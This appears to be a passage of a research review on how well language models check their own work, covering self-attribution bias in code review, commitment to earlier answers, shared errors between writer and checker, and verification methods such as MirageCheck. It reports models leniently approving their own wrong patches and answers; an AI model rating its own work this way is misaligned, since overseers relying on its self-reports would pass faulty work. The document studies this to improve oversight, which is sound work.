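Ratings are useful for review if they are higher for correct patches than for wrong ones. A common measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every correct patch is rated above every wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5.

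Suppose the coding agent reviews four functions in a fresh context. It rates the two correct ones 8 and 9 and the two wrong ones 3 and 5. All four pairings of a correct function with a wrong one are in the right order, so the AUROC is 4/4 = 1. It then rates the same functions in its own turn, giving the correct ones the same ratings but the wrong ones 5 and 8. Three pairings are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. If the agent had instead added one point to every original rating, the order would not have changed and the AUROC would still be 1.

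In the code correctness test, Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in a later turn. A wrong patch would outrank a correct one about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the same turn. The AUROC dropped because ratings of wrong patches rose more than ratings of correct ones. An equal rise would have left the order unchanged. Correct patches may have had less room to rise if they already scored near the top of the scale, but even then the ratings became worse at separating wrong patches from correct ones. An agent that submits anything it rates 7 or higher would now submit one of its two wrong functions.

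In a fresh context, the reviewer could tell failing patches from passing ones almost perfectly (0.99), so a lack of the knowledge needed to judge them does not explain this case.

The paper is inconsistent about which models these figures describe. In the text, the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 4. According to the caption of a plot of the ratings, GPT-5 wrote the patches and rated them on-policy, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them off-policy. The paper also attributes the 0.99 result to the fresh context in one passage and to the off-policy versions of the other two formats in another. If the caption, which is more specific, is right, GPT-5 both wrote and rated the patches in the comparison between 0.99 and the two lower figures. The off-policy comparison would be weaker evidence because it replaces GPT-5 with Claude as the reviewer, and the two may differ in how well they review code.

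### A label, a position and an author

Telling a model that it wrote a patch does not by itself produce the bias. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in the fresh-context format and changed only the stated author, naming the model itself, another model or nobody. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across these conditions. Ratings moved much further when the model had written the patch and it appeared in the model's own turn, even with no statement about who wrote it.

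Asking for the rating in a later turn isn't enough to raise it either, at least for code. Each model also rated the other models' patches, both in a fresh context and in a later turn. Ratings rose in the later turn mainly when the model had written the patch itself. If a developer sets the pass mark by testing a model on other models' patches, more wrong patches will therefore pass than the test predicted when the model rates its own.

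Fixed examples sometimes revealed the bias. Models underrated risk in 200 prepared computer scenarios, none of which contained their own live actions. On fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, however, only three of the ten models gave lower harm ratings on average when the essays were presented as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered its ratings the most, by 0.74 points. The other seven models rated the essays as more harmful, with Gemma 3 27B raising its ratings by 2.42 points.

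Even the on-policy tests did not fully match live use. The researchers removed the reasoning that had led to a patch before asking for a rating, and some patches came from an earlier run of the same model. They think this may have made the measured bias smaller than in a real system. They also did not test long, multi-turn tasks in which an agent reviews its work after hours of other activity.

### Whether leniency remains in a fresh context

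Comparing formats doesn't show whether a model still favours its own work in a fresh context. When a reader asked about this in a public discussion of the results, Khullar and colleagues gave the average correctness rating for every combination of reviewer and author. In a fresh context, models rated their own patches about the same as other models' patches, and the researchers described any systematic leniency there as minimal.

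The reader agreed that models clearly judged themselves more leniently once the patch was in the assistant's turn, but found it odd that almost every reviewer rated GPT-5's patches lower on average than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. The reader wondered whether the ratings were very informative. The low average ratings for GPT-5 are hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99, unless the ratings separate good from bad patches by one model but don't compare well across models.

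The averages are therefore weak evidence that a fresh context removes all leniency. They also combine correct and wrong patches, while Jin and colleagues found extra leniency in fresh contexts by looking only at wrong answers. A fresh context does remove the large shift due to position. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) likewise found that review in a new session beat repeated review in the same one.

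An average over models can hide large differences between them, too. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), ten models modernised old code and then judged whether the new version still behaved like the original. They approved 83 (31.7%) of the 262 changes that had altered its behaviour. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. The model that altered behaviour most often, in 65% of cases, caught essentially all of its errors, so a model's skill at writing code is evidently a poor guide to how well it reviews that code. These rates don't measure how much of the failure depends on authorship, since a model might have missed the same errors in someone else's code.

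### Why longer reasoning did not help

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. By contrast, Tsui found almost no self-correction blind spot in reasoning models, perhaps because most of the errors in those tests did not come from the model itself. A model that redid the calculation would probably get a different result and notice the conflict, but a model that reasons about its own patch may repeat the steps that produced the mistake.

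The tasks and comparisons also differ. Tsui counted correct final answers to problems that a model could solve again, while a risk rating has no calculation to repeat. Tsui also compared models that write out their reasoning with models that don't, whereas the budget test compared shorter and longer reasoning within one model. A model could learn in training to recheck its work and still gain little from reasoning longer.

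The bias weakened in some cases when the model reasoned for longer. Khullar and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes the situation less on-policy because it puts more text between the model and its action.

### Sticking to an earlier answer

A model may be lenient because it treats its earlier output as a commitment. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with much simpler material. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then offered advice that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or contained nothing, and let the model change its answer. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

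The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information. When the prompt credited the visible answer to another model, the model changed its answer about as often with the first answer visible (33.2%) as with it hidden (31.3%).

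Simple copying doesn't explain this. Kumaran and colleagues asked the model an easier question, which of two numbers is even, and replaced its first answer with a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for answers it had actually given. Even when its answer was visible, the model changed it in 39.2% of cases after receiving advice that disagreed.

The label had a much larger effect here than it did for the insecure patches. Khullar and colleagues labeled patches in the user's turn, where the model had made no commitment. Kumaran and colleagues used a label to mark an answer as someone else's when the model would otherwise have taken it as its own. Perhaps a label can cancel a commitment more easily than it can create one. However, an "own" label did raise scores in the experiment on story selections described earlier, so this can't be a general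 rule.

### Hiding a model's premature answers

An earlier answer can also mislead a model that now has all the facts. In May 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, gave Qwen3-8B mathematics problems in pieces, one per turn. The model often committed itself to an answer before it had the whole problem, and that answer stayed in the conversation. Once the model had every piece, the researchers compared the probability of the correct answer with that of its own earlier wrong answer:

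margin = log *p*(correct answer) − log *p*(earlier wrong answer)

Both terms adjust for the answer's length. In 324 of 537 cases the margin was zero or negative, which means the model assigned its earlier wrong answer at least as high a likelihood as the correct one. In the other 213, it already assigned the correct answer a higher likelihood.

The researchers then masked the passages in which the model had committed too early. The margin rose by an average of 0.861 in the 324 cases and 0.005 in the rest. For a one-token answer, a rise of 0.861 multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 2.4.

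The premature answers clearly did harm in the first group. But some of the contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the cases. Cases went into the first group because the wrong answer had a high probability, so they had more room to improve when the text supporting that answer was masked. Masking also removes a number that the model might simply copy. The result therefore doesn't show that the model kept the number because the model itself had written it.

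In another test, Lin and colleagues gave the model complete problems, and it solved 90.2% of them. It solved 33.0% when they inserted an assistant turn that presented a wrong answer as already checked, and 63.1% when they put the same wrong number in the user's message as a hint. The two versions also differed in wording and layout, so the researchers warn against treating the gap between them as a measure of how much more weight the model gives its own statements than a user's.

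If a model's commitment to its earlier replies always did harm, removing those replies should nearly always help. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a result close to this. Three models each attempted 48 tasks with and without their earlier replies. A model succeeded only without them in 34 cases and only with them in 5.

A larger experiment gave a more mixed result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had five models write their final answers again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 when models had to call software functions and fell by 0.133 when they had to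 write code. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 edits to single replies that had made a large difference, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

Earlier replies can contain useful work as well as mistakes, and a model can repeat a mistake without defending it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code that used one method of mapping data and later asked for a different method. The model introduced a bug by copying a setting from its earlier code, but it wrote a correct version when that code was left out of its context.

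### The trace an answer leaves

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked inside models for the mark that an earlier answer leaves. In this November 2026 study, 22 open-weight models answered pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how that single word affected the second:

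coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". If the chance of a second "Yes" is 0.8 after a first "Yes" and 0.5 after a first "No", the coupling is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about 1.39. A negative coupling means that a second "Yes" is less likely after a first "Yes" than after a first "No".

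In each model, the first answer shifted the activations in much the same direction whatever the topic. When Armstrong removed this direction from a range of layers, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%.

The pull often went against the first answer, so it is hard to describe as a drive for consistency. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, only 19% of the question pairs had positive coupling. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the share was 12% when the model played a survey respondent and 81% when it played a helpful assistant. A negative pull can be consistent, since calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Either way, an earlier answer can strongly affect a later judgement without making it more favourable. The experiment also inserted the first answers and never had the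 models rate them, so it examines a possible component of self-attribution bias and does not measure the bias itself.

### Recognition without a label

A tendency to stand by whatever appears in the assistant's turn doesn't explain why models rated their own patches more leniently than other models' patches in the same place. The model would also have to respond to the text itself. G. and Lindsey (2026) measured one such response in *From Simulation to Enaction* using entropy, which is low when a model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token and high when it spreads the probability across many.

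Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. For Llama-3.1-70B, placing text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further, and the difference between its own text and other text was largest there. This resembles the code ratings, where the bias was strongest when a model's own patch appeared in its own turn.

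G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether someone else had written the opening of its answer, and it could often tell by comparing the text with the topic it had planned to write about. When they altered the internal record of that plan, its verdict changed, but the part of the alteration that involved entropy and surprise had no effect. Explicit reports of authorship therefore seem to use a different mechanism from the one that responds to the model's own text. A label naming the author might affect only the first mechanism, which may also help explain why such labels had so little effect.

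The link to leniency is still a guess, because the models in this study didn't rate anything. Low entropy on a model's own text is also closely related to low perplexity, so the result doesn't separate recognition from familiarity. Llama's entropy also fell when its own text appeared in a user turn, where Khullar and colleagues saw little bias, so the drop in entropy could explain their results only in combination with the text's position.

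Training could create the connection. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to act as coherent agents may make them worse at judging themselves. G. and Lindsey found that a base model, before any post-training, showed no difference between its own text and other text. In OLMo-3, an open model with saved versions from each training stage, the difference first appeared after training on example answers, and only in the assistant's turn. Later training on preferred answers extended it to other positions.

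But training that changes how a model responds to its own text doesn't always make it agree with itself more. In all three of Armstrong's pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, instruction tuning increased the share of questions on which the internal trace of a first "Yes" pushed the next answer towards "No". In Mistral-7B, that share rose from 0% to 49%. Training can also weaken the influence of earlier answers. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer after a piecemeal conversation as it would after a complete prompt. This raised its accuracy from 33.0% to 89.3% when the false "checked" solution was in the assistant's turn.

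A combination of commitment and recognition fits the code ratings best, with the model committed mainly to text that it registers as its own. However, the evidence for recognition has a weakness. Khullar and colleagues say in an appendix that in their cross-model tests they told the reviewer that another model had written the output. If they did so throughout, those tests changed the stated author as well as the real one, and Kumaran and colleagues found that telling a model that another model wrote the output can remove the effect by itself. A cleaner test would leave a model's live patch in its own turn but credit it to another model. If the bias survived, implicit recognition would be the better explanation. If it vanished, the model's leniency would depend on believing that the patch was its own.

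## When the checker repeats the mistake: shared knowledge and reasoning

Hiding the author's name and clearing the context remove the cues that a patch is the model's own, but they give the reviewer no new knowledge. A coding agent that reviews `total` in a new conversation still has to work out where `range(n)` stops and may make the same mistake again.

### Checking by solving again

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, described this kind of check mathematically. (They are not one of the Chen groups discussed earlier.) In their model, a judge with no reference answer first works out its own answer and then accepts the candidate answer if the two match. Let *c* be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and let *k* be the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a correct candidate with probability *c*. It accepts a wrong one only if it makes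 the same mistake itself. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong answers, that happens with probability (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1), and

AUROC = ½ × (1 + *c* − (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1))

With four options and *c* = 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. If the judge can only guess at the problem, *c* is 0.25 and it accepts 25% of both correct and wrong answers. Its AUROC is then 0.5, no better than chance.

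An even spread of mistakes is unlikely when the same model writes and judges the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a version in which ρ is the probability that the judge repeats the candidate's error:

AUROC = ½ × (1 + *c* − ρ)

If the judge in the example repeats half of the errors, its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.60, even though it still solves as many problems. If ρ is larger than *c*, the judge does worse than guessing.

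On real tasks, Chen and colleagues found that judges' scores were no better than chance for research mathematics but usable for factual questions and graduate-level science. They limit the model to tasks where the judge has only its own solution to go on. A quick local check, such as testing a boundary case or the units of a result, can avoid the problem. An agent that runs `total(1)` and gets 0 instead of 1 has found the bug, even if its reasoning about `range` is wrong.

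Recognising a fact can also be easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to answer "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" before they could answer "What is the cure?", and they kept the first ability longer when training moved on to other material. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order on real data such as share prices and basketball scores.

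This advantage may not help a reviewer reject outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as well as the new one. Similarly, a coding agent that has learned the current form of a software function might write it correctly but still approve a patch that uses the old form.

### Missing facts and repeated reasoning

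A model has a knowledge gap if it lacks a fact no matter how the question is worded. It has a shared reasoning pattern if it has the relevant facts but makes the same reasoning error whenever it solves the problem or checks an answer to it. Three tests help distinguish these two causes from each other and from random error.

| Test | Knowledge gap | Shared reasoning | Chance slip |
|---|---|---|---|
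| Ask only where `range(n)` stops | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Have the model write `total` several more times | Usually wrong | Usually wrong in the same way | Usually right |
| State the rule for `range` in the prompt | Usually fixes the loop | Often leaves it wrong | Makes little difference |

No single test is conclusive. Stating the rule can also prompt a model to use knowledge it already had, so a corrected loop suggests a knowledge gap only if the model also failed the first test. A wrong answer to one direct question doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

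Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often a model has stored a fact but can't recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and had it supply the rest. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, it had to name the club where Oasis played its first show, and the band that played its first show at that club.

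GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, the failure rate fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, but at most 20% of those it had not stored. For strong models, many apparent knowledge gaps are failures of recall, at least for single facts from an encyclopedia. The study doesn't cover code, long arguments or images.

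The models in this study had more trouble with reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. A reviewer rarely gets a list. It sees the wrong answer and has to think of the right one itself, so it may fail to recall a fact it could have recognised.

### Errors that survive resampling

Resampling means having a model answer the same question again with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Many systems use it to detect errors, on the assumption that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that break this assumption. They compared a model's most likely answer to a question with 15 random samples, and called the answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as it.

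Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. Self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Answering again therefore reveals a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

Tan and colleagues then compared ways of detecting errors in four models on trivia and science questions. A measure of how much the samples differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, mostly worse than guessing. This is partly because self-consistent errors by definition don't vary, while correct answers sometimes do, so the measure often ranks the errors as more trustworthy.

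Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better, but this method was also weaker on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on other errors. Even classifiers trained on the model's hidden states did worse on self-consistent errors.

Tan and colleagues don't determine the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Resampling can rule out a chance slip, but it can't distinguish a false belief from a bad habit of reasoning, because either would produce the same mistake in all 16 samples.

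### How six models judged their own wrong answers

Jin and colleagues' audit is the most detailed study of a model checking itself in a fresh context. They tested six open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether a finding is present. After a model answered a question, the same model saw the image, the question and the proposed answer in a new conversation and had to judge whether the answer was correct.

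The verifiers accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong answers across the 30 combinations of model and collection, and about half of their verdicts overall were wrong. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations.

These figures could mean only that the models are lenient with everyone. To isolate own-error acceptance, Jin and colleagues used a crossed design, in which six verifiers each judged all 20,394 wrong answers from every model, for a total of 122,364 judgments. The name of the model that wrote each answer was hidden. They then used a statistical model to estimate the extra tendency of verifiers to accept their own errors, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was in general and how easily each generator's errors got past all the verifiers.

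They express this tendency as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If a verifier accepts 60 of 100 wrong answers by other models, the odds of acceptance are 60/40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 means the odds for its own wrong answers are 2.32 times as high, or 3.48. That is a probability of 3.48/4.48, so it would accept about 78 of 100. With an odds ratio of 8.53, the odds would be 12.8 and it would accept about 93. The odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the two probabilities, which is only about 1.5 in the last case.

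All six odds ratios were clearly above 1. The table also shows a smaller test of 1,200 answers, half of them correct. In that test, "extra acceptance" is how much more often a verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, in percentage points.

| Verifier | Odds ratio for own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
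| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

On average, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant, and Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for one's own output can't fully explain why verifiers accept their own errors. But the difference comes mainly from Gemma, Lingshu and Huatuo, and it is reversed for Phi-4.

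The 10.5 points on correct answers may not reflect self-preference either. A model that checks an answer by solving the question again will tend to reach its own earlier answer, right or wrong. It will be less likely to confirm another model's correct answer to a question it can't solve. Solving again would therefore make it accept its own answers more often in both columns, as self-preference would.

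Jin and colleagues say that the crossed design doesn't identify the cause. Shared blind spots or the style of the answers could produce the odds ratios. Style seems a less plausible explanation here than for essays or documented code, because the prompt asked for concise answers, but nobody tested this by rewording the answers.

### What a second attempt can catch

Hiding the proposed answer so that it can't mislead the verifier may not prevent the verifier from repeating the mistake. Jin and colleagues had the models re-solve questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it.

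If a system uses a second attempt as its check and flags an answer whenever the two attempts disagree, 79 out of 100 wrong answers would pass because the model repeats itself, leaving at most 21 for the check to catch. Even when the check catches an error, the second answer may also be wrong. In a smaller sample of 1,503 wrong answers, Jin and colleagues found that only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, while 75.7% repeated the error or were compatible with it. At that rate, the system would have the right answer available in about 8 of the 100 cases, and two different wrong answers in most of the other flagged cases. Tsui found a similar rate in small text models, which corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of natural errors when he moved those errors to the user's turn.

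A second attempt also disagrees with some correct answers. On one of the five collections, withdrawing an acceptance whenever the attempts disagreed cut false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9% but raised false rejection from 14.8% to 18.7%.

Repeated solving is only part of the explanation. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues showed Phi-4 two different answers to the same question, one at a time. It accepted both in 187 of 255 cases, and in 63 of the 68 cases where one answer was "yes" and the other "no". A judge that compared each answer with its own solution could not accept two opposite answers. Phi-4 often seems to have agreed with whatever it was shown, much as Davidson and colleagues' retrained models accepted both the old fact and the new one.

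Another possibility is that the models hardly used the image. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one from the same collection. About two thirds of the false acceptances remained, as did 70% of the acceptances of correct answers, so the image had some influence on the verdicts but didn't help much in telling right answers from wrong ones. Marking the relevant region of the image lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of correct answers by 6.4, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

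They also tested supplying evidence directly, using 40 images with a box drawn around one feature and questions such as whether the centre of the box was left or right of the middle of the image. Some prompts included the coordinate needed to answer the question, some included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant, and some included neither. The verifiers gave a correct verdict in 57% of cases with the deciding coordinate, 44% with the irrelevant one and 48% with neither.

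The result shows that extra information helps only when it is relevant. But the improvement is small, given that the prompt had practically answered the question. Even excluding replies with no readable verdict, the models were right only 60% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. They no longer lacked any information, so at least some of these small models' errors must have been failures of reasoning.

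### A check that can contradict the answer

A second opinion from the same model is weak evidence, but a disagreement between two attempts can show what needs checking. Jin and colleagues based a procedure called MirageCheck on this idea. It rechecks only answers the verifier has accepted, running each step in a fresh context. For example, if the model says that a chest X-ray shows fluid on the left and then accepts that answer, MirageCheck rechecks it.

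1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. Suppose it now says "right". A further call sees both answers but not the image, and turns the disagreement into a neutral question: on which side is the fluid?
2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it observes. The record can't change after this point.
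3. **Bind.** The model sees the record and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was the original, and picks the one that the record supports. If it picks "left", the acceptance stands. If it picks "right", the system withdraws it.

The second answer doesn't count as a vote. In one comparison, treating it as a vote left accuracy at 63.0%, while using the recorded evidence to choose between the answers raised accuracy to 64.3%. Separating the steps also matters, since false acceptance rose by 3 points when the observer in the second step could see the two competing answers.

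Jin and colleagues first tested an early form of the check to see whether it withdrew false acceptances rather than true ones. It withdrew 23.9% of the false acceptances (2,809 wrong answers) and 12.1% of the true ones (1,064 correct answers).

The full MirageCheck procedure did better than the strongest existing method tested, in which the model lists what it sees before it learns the proposed answer. False acceptance fell from 59% to 40% in one table and 45% in another, although both tables average the same 30 combinations. Balanced accuracy rose from about 58% to 60% or 61%, which is still poor because guessing would score 50%.

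On the collection where simple re-solving had cut false acceptance to 64.9%, MirageCheck cut it to 40.3% but raised false rejection from its original 14.8% to 31.4%. Withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random gave a lower balanced accuracy than no recheck, so MirageCheck's selection of which acceptances to withdraw is better than chance. It needed about nine model requests per answer. On the hardest collection, its balanced accuracy was slightly below that of the ordinary check, and it helped MedGemma, the model with the highest odds ratio, very little compared with the existing method.

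MirageCheck withdrew more false acceptances than disagreement between two attempts would have caught, presumably because some answers that counted as compatible still differed enough to give the model something specific to look for. But the same model also makes the observation, so if it consistently misreads a scan, it may do so again when answering the neutral question.

### Five rounds of feedback

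A false acceptance does more damage when a system uses the verdict to decide what to do next. Jin and colleagues tested a loop of up to five rounds in which a model answered, a fresh copy of the same model gave a verdict and an explanation, and the model tried again after seeing both.

On the five collections, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and only 1.5% to 5.9% became correct. In a matched comparison that began with 6,000 answers, the loop lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%.

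The wording of the retry prompt may explain part of that fall. The prompt contains the verdict, followed by the same request for a corrected answer whether the verdict was "correct" or "incorrect". A model told that its answer was right and then asked to correct it may change a good answer.

When MirageCheck supplied the verdicts, final accuracy was 41.3%, almost unchanged from the start. The verifier accepted 42.7% of initially wrong answers at least once while they were still wrong, down from 87.7%. Better verdicts therefore prevented a loss of accuracy but led to few net corrections, which fits the re-solving result. A model told that its answer is wrong still has to find a better one, and these models seldom could. Some combinations did gain a lot, such as Qwen3-VL-8B on one collection, where it finished at 59.5% with MirageCheck and 34.0% without it.

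### Frontier models grading their own mathematics

Much stronger models also miss errors when they check by reasoning alone. *Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake. Models then had to judge every step, and the table shows some of the results.

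| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The weak verifiers hardly rejected any steps, so they almost never rejected a correct one. The ranking roughly follows how well the models solve such problems themselves, as we would expect if checking a solution amounts to solving the problem again. Even GPT-5 identified the first wrong step in only 63% of the flawed solutions.

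When the three generators graded their own solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer of its own errors than of either other model's. GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so under the crossed design used for the medical images, much of this gap would be attributed to Gemini's errors being hard for every verifier rather than to own-error acceptance. Gemini also accepted 93% of its own correct steps but 85% of GPT-5's. Like most of the medical verifiers, it was less likely to accept correct work from another model.

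*Hard2Verify* also reports that models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, and takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the solver's score is easy to beat, because a verifier that accepts every step matches it, and one that rejects a few more wrong steps than correct ones exceeds it.

The benchmark also tested two ways of using more computation on a check. Letting gpt-oss-20B reason for longer raised its score, which balances the two rates in the table, from 60 to 71 out of 100. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 short judgments made almost no difference. If the misses had been random, voting should have removed many of them. The short judgments evidently shared their errors, and the model caught some of these only when it reasoned for longer.

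### How far the medical results carry over

When Jin and colleagues compared samples of medical and everyday images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on the everyday images in the five models they tried, so the 71.0% from the medical audit is not a general rate. A model may also misread a scan because of a visual failure that has no counterpart in text.

However, a similar pattern appears in text, in a model several times larger. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its own answers. The model accepted 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones.

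They also gave the model wrong answers from other sources, using 1,929 of the questions. It accepted 59% of its own errors on this set, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 2% of answers taken from unrelated questions. The first two figures correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.2, within the range for the medical models, but the comparison is much less fair. The model's own errors all come from questions it had failed, while GPT-4o's wrong answers cover the whole set, including many questions the model could answer, whose wrong answers it could reject because it knew the right ones. The prompt also described the outside answers as another candidate's.

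The same experiment suggests that some of the accepted errors were not gaps in knowledge. When Kumaran and colleagues let the model answer again after the check, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Random variation can't explain the gain, because each time the model gave its most likely answer in that context. Among the wrong answers that the model changed, its stated confidence did not predict which changes would succeed, but its activations just after the first answer did so slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.61). The activations apparently contained some information, missing from the stated confidence, about whether the model could fix an answer.

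There is no crossed study like the medical one for stronger models. The nearest evidence is from code, where Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 seldom made a wrong judgment but was far more likely to overlook its own failures than other models'. More capable models may therefore overlook fewer errors, but the ones they miss may be no less concentrated in their own work.

Training can also reduce this problem. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after practising that task. They also became better at checking other models' solutions, so the training seems to have improved their general ability to find errors, and not only made them stricter about their own solutions.

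## How much a separate critic removes

A developer who doesn't trust a model to check its own work can give the job to a separate critic. The critic might be the same model in a fresh context, another model from the same family (a large Llama model checking a small one, for example), or a model from a different developer.

A fresh context removes only the effect of the text's position in the conversation. The critic still has the generator's weights, so it may recognise the text, prefer its familiar style or repeat the generator's mistakes.

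A critic from the same model family as the writer has different weights, so it is not judging its own text. However, the developer has usually trained both models on similar data with similar methods, so the critic may still find the style familiar and lack the same facts. A critic from another developer is most likely to differ in style, knowledge and reasoning, but models from different developers still share many errors.

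### Verifier gain

To compare critics, we need to know how much each one improves the answers that get through. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement verifier gain:

verifier gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the generator's answers

Suppose the coding agent writes 100 functions and 70 are correct. A verifier that accepts all of them leaves accuracy at 70%, a gain of zero. A verifier that accepts 90% of the correct functions and 60% of the wrong ones passes 63 correct and 18 wrong, so 77.8% of the accepted functions are correct and the gain is 7.8 points. If it accepted only 30% of the wrong ones, it would pass 9 of them instead of 18, and 87.5% of the accepted functions would be correct. Halving the false acceptance rate therefore more than doubles the gain, from 7.8 points to 17.5.

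Verifier gain is meant to predict the benefit of rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 pairings of 12 models. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and predicted it better with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three.

Verifier gain can overstate the benefit if the generator's errors don't vary. If the agent writes the same wrong loop every time, each rejection produces another copy until the verifier accepts one or the attempts run out. Tan and colleagues found that such self-consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors as models get larger. A good verifier is still useful in these cases if the system can withhold a rejected answer or ask a person for help.

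### Thirty-seven models checking each other

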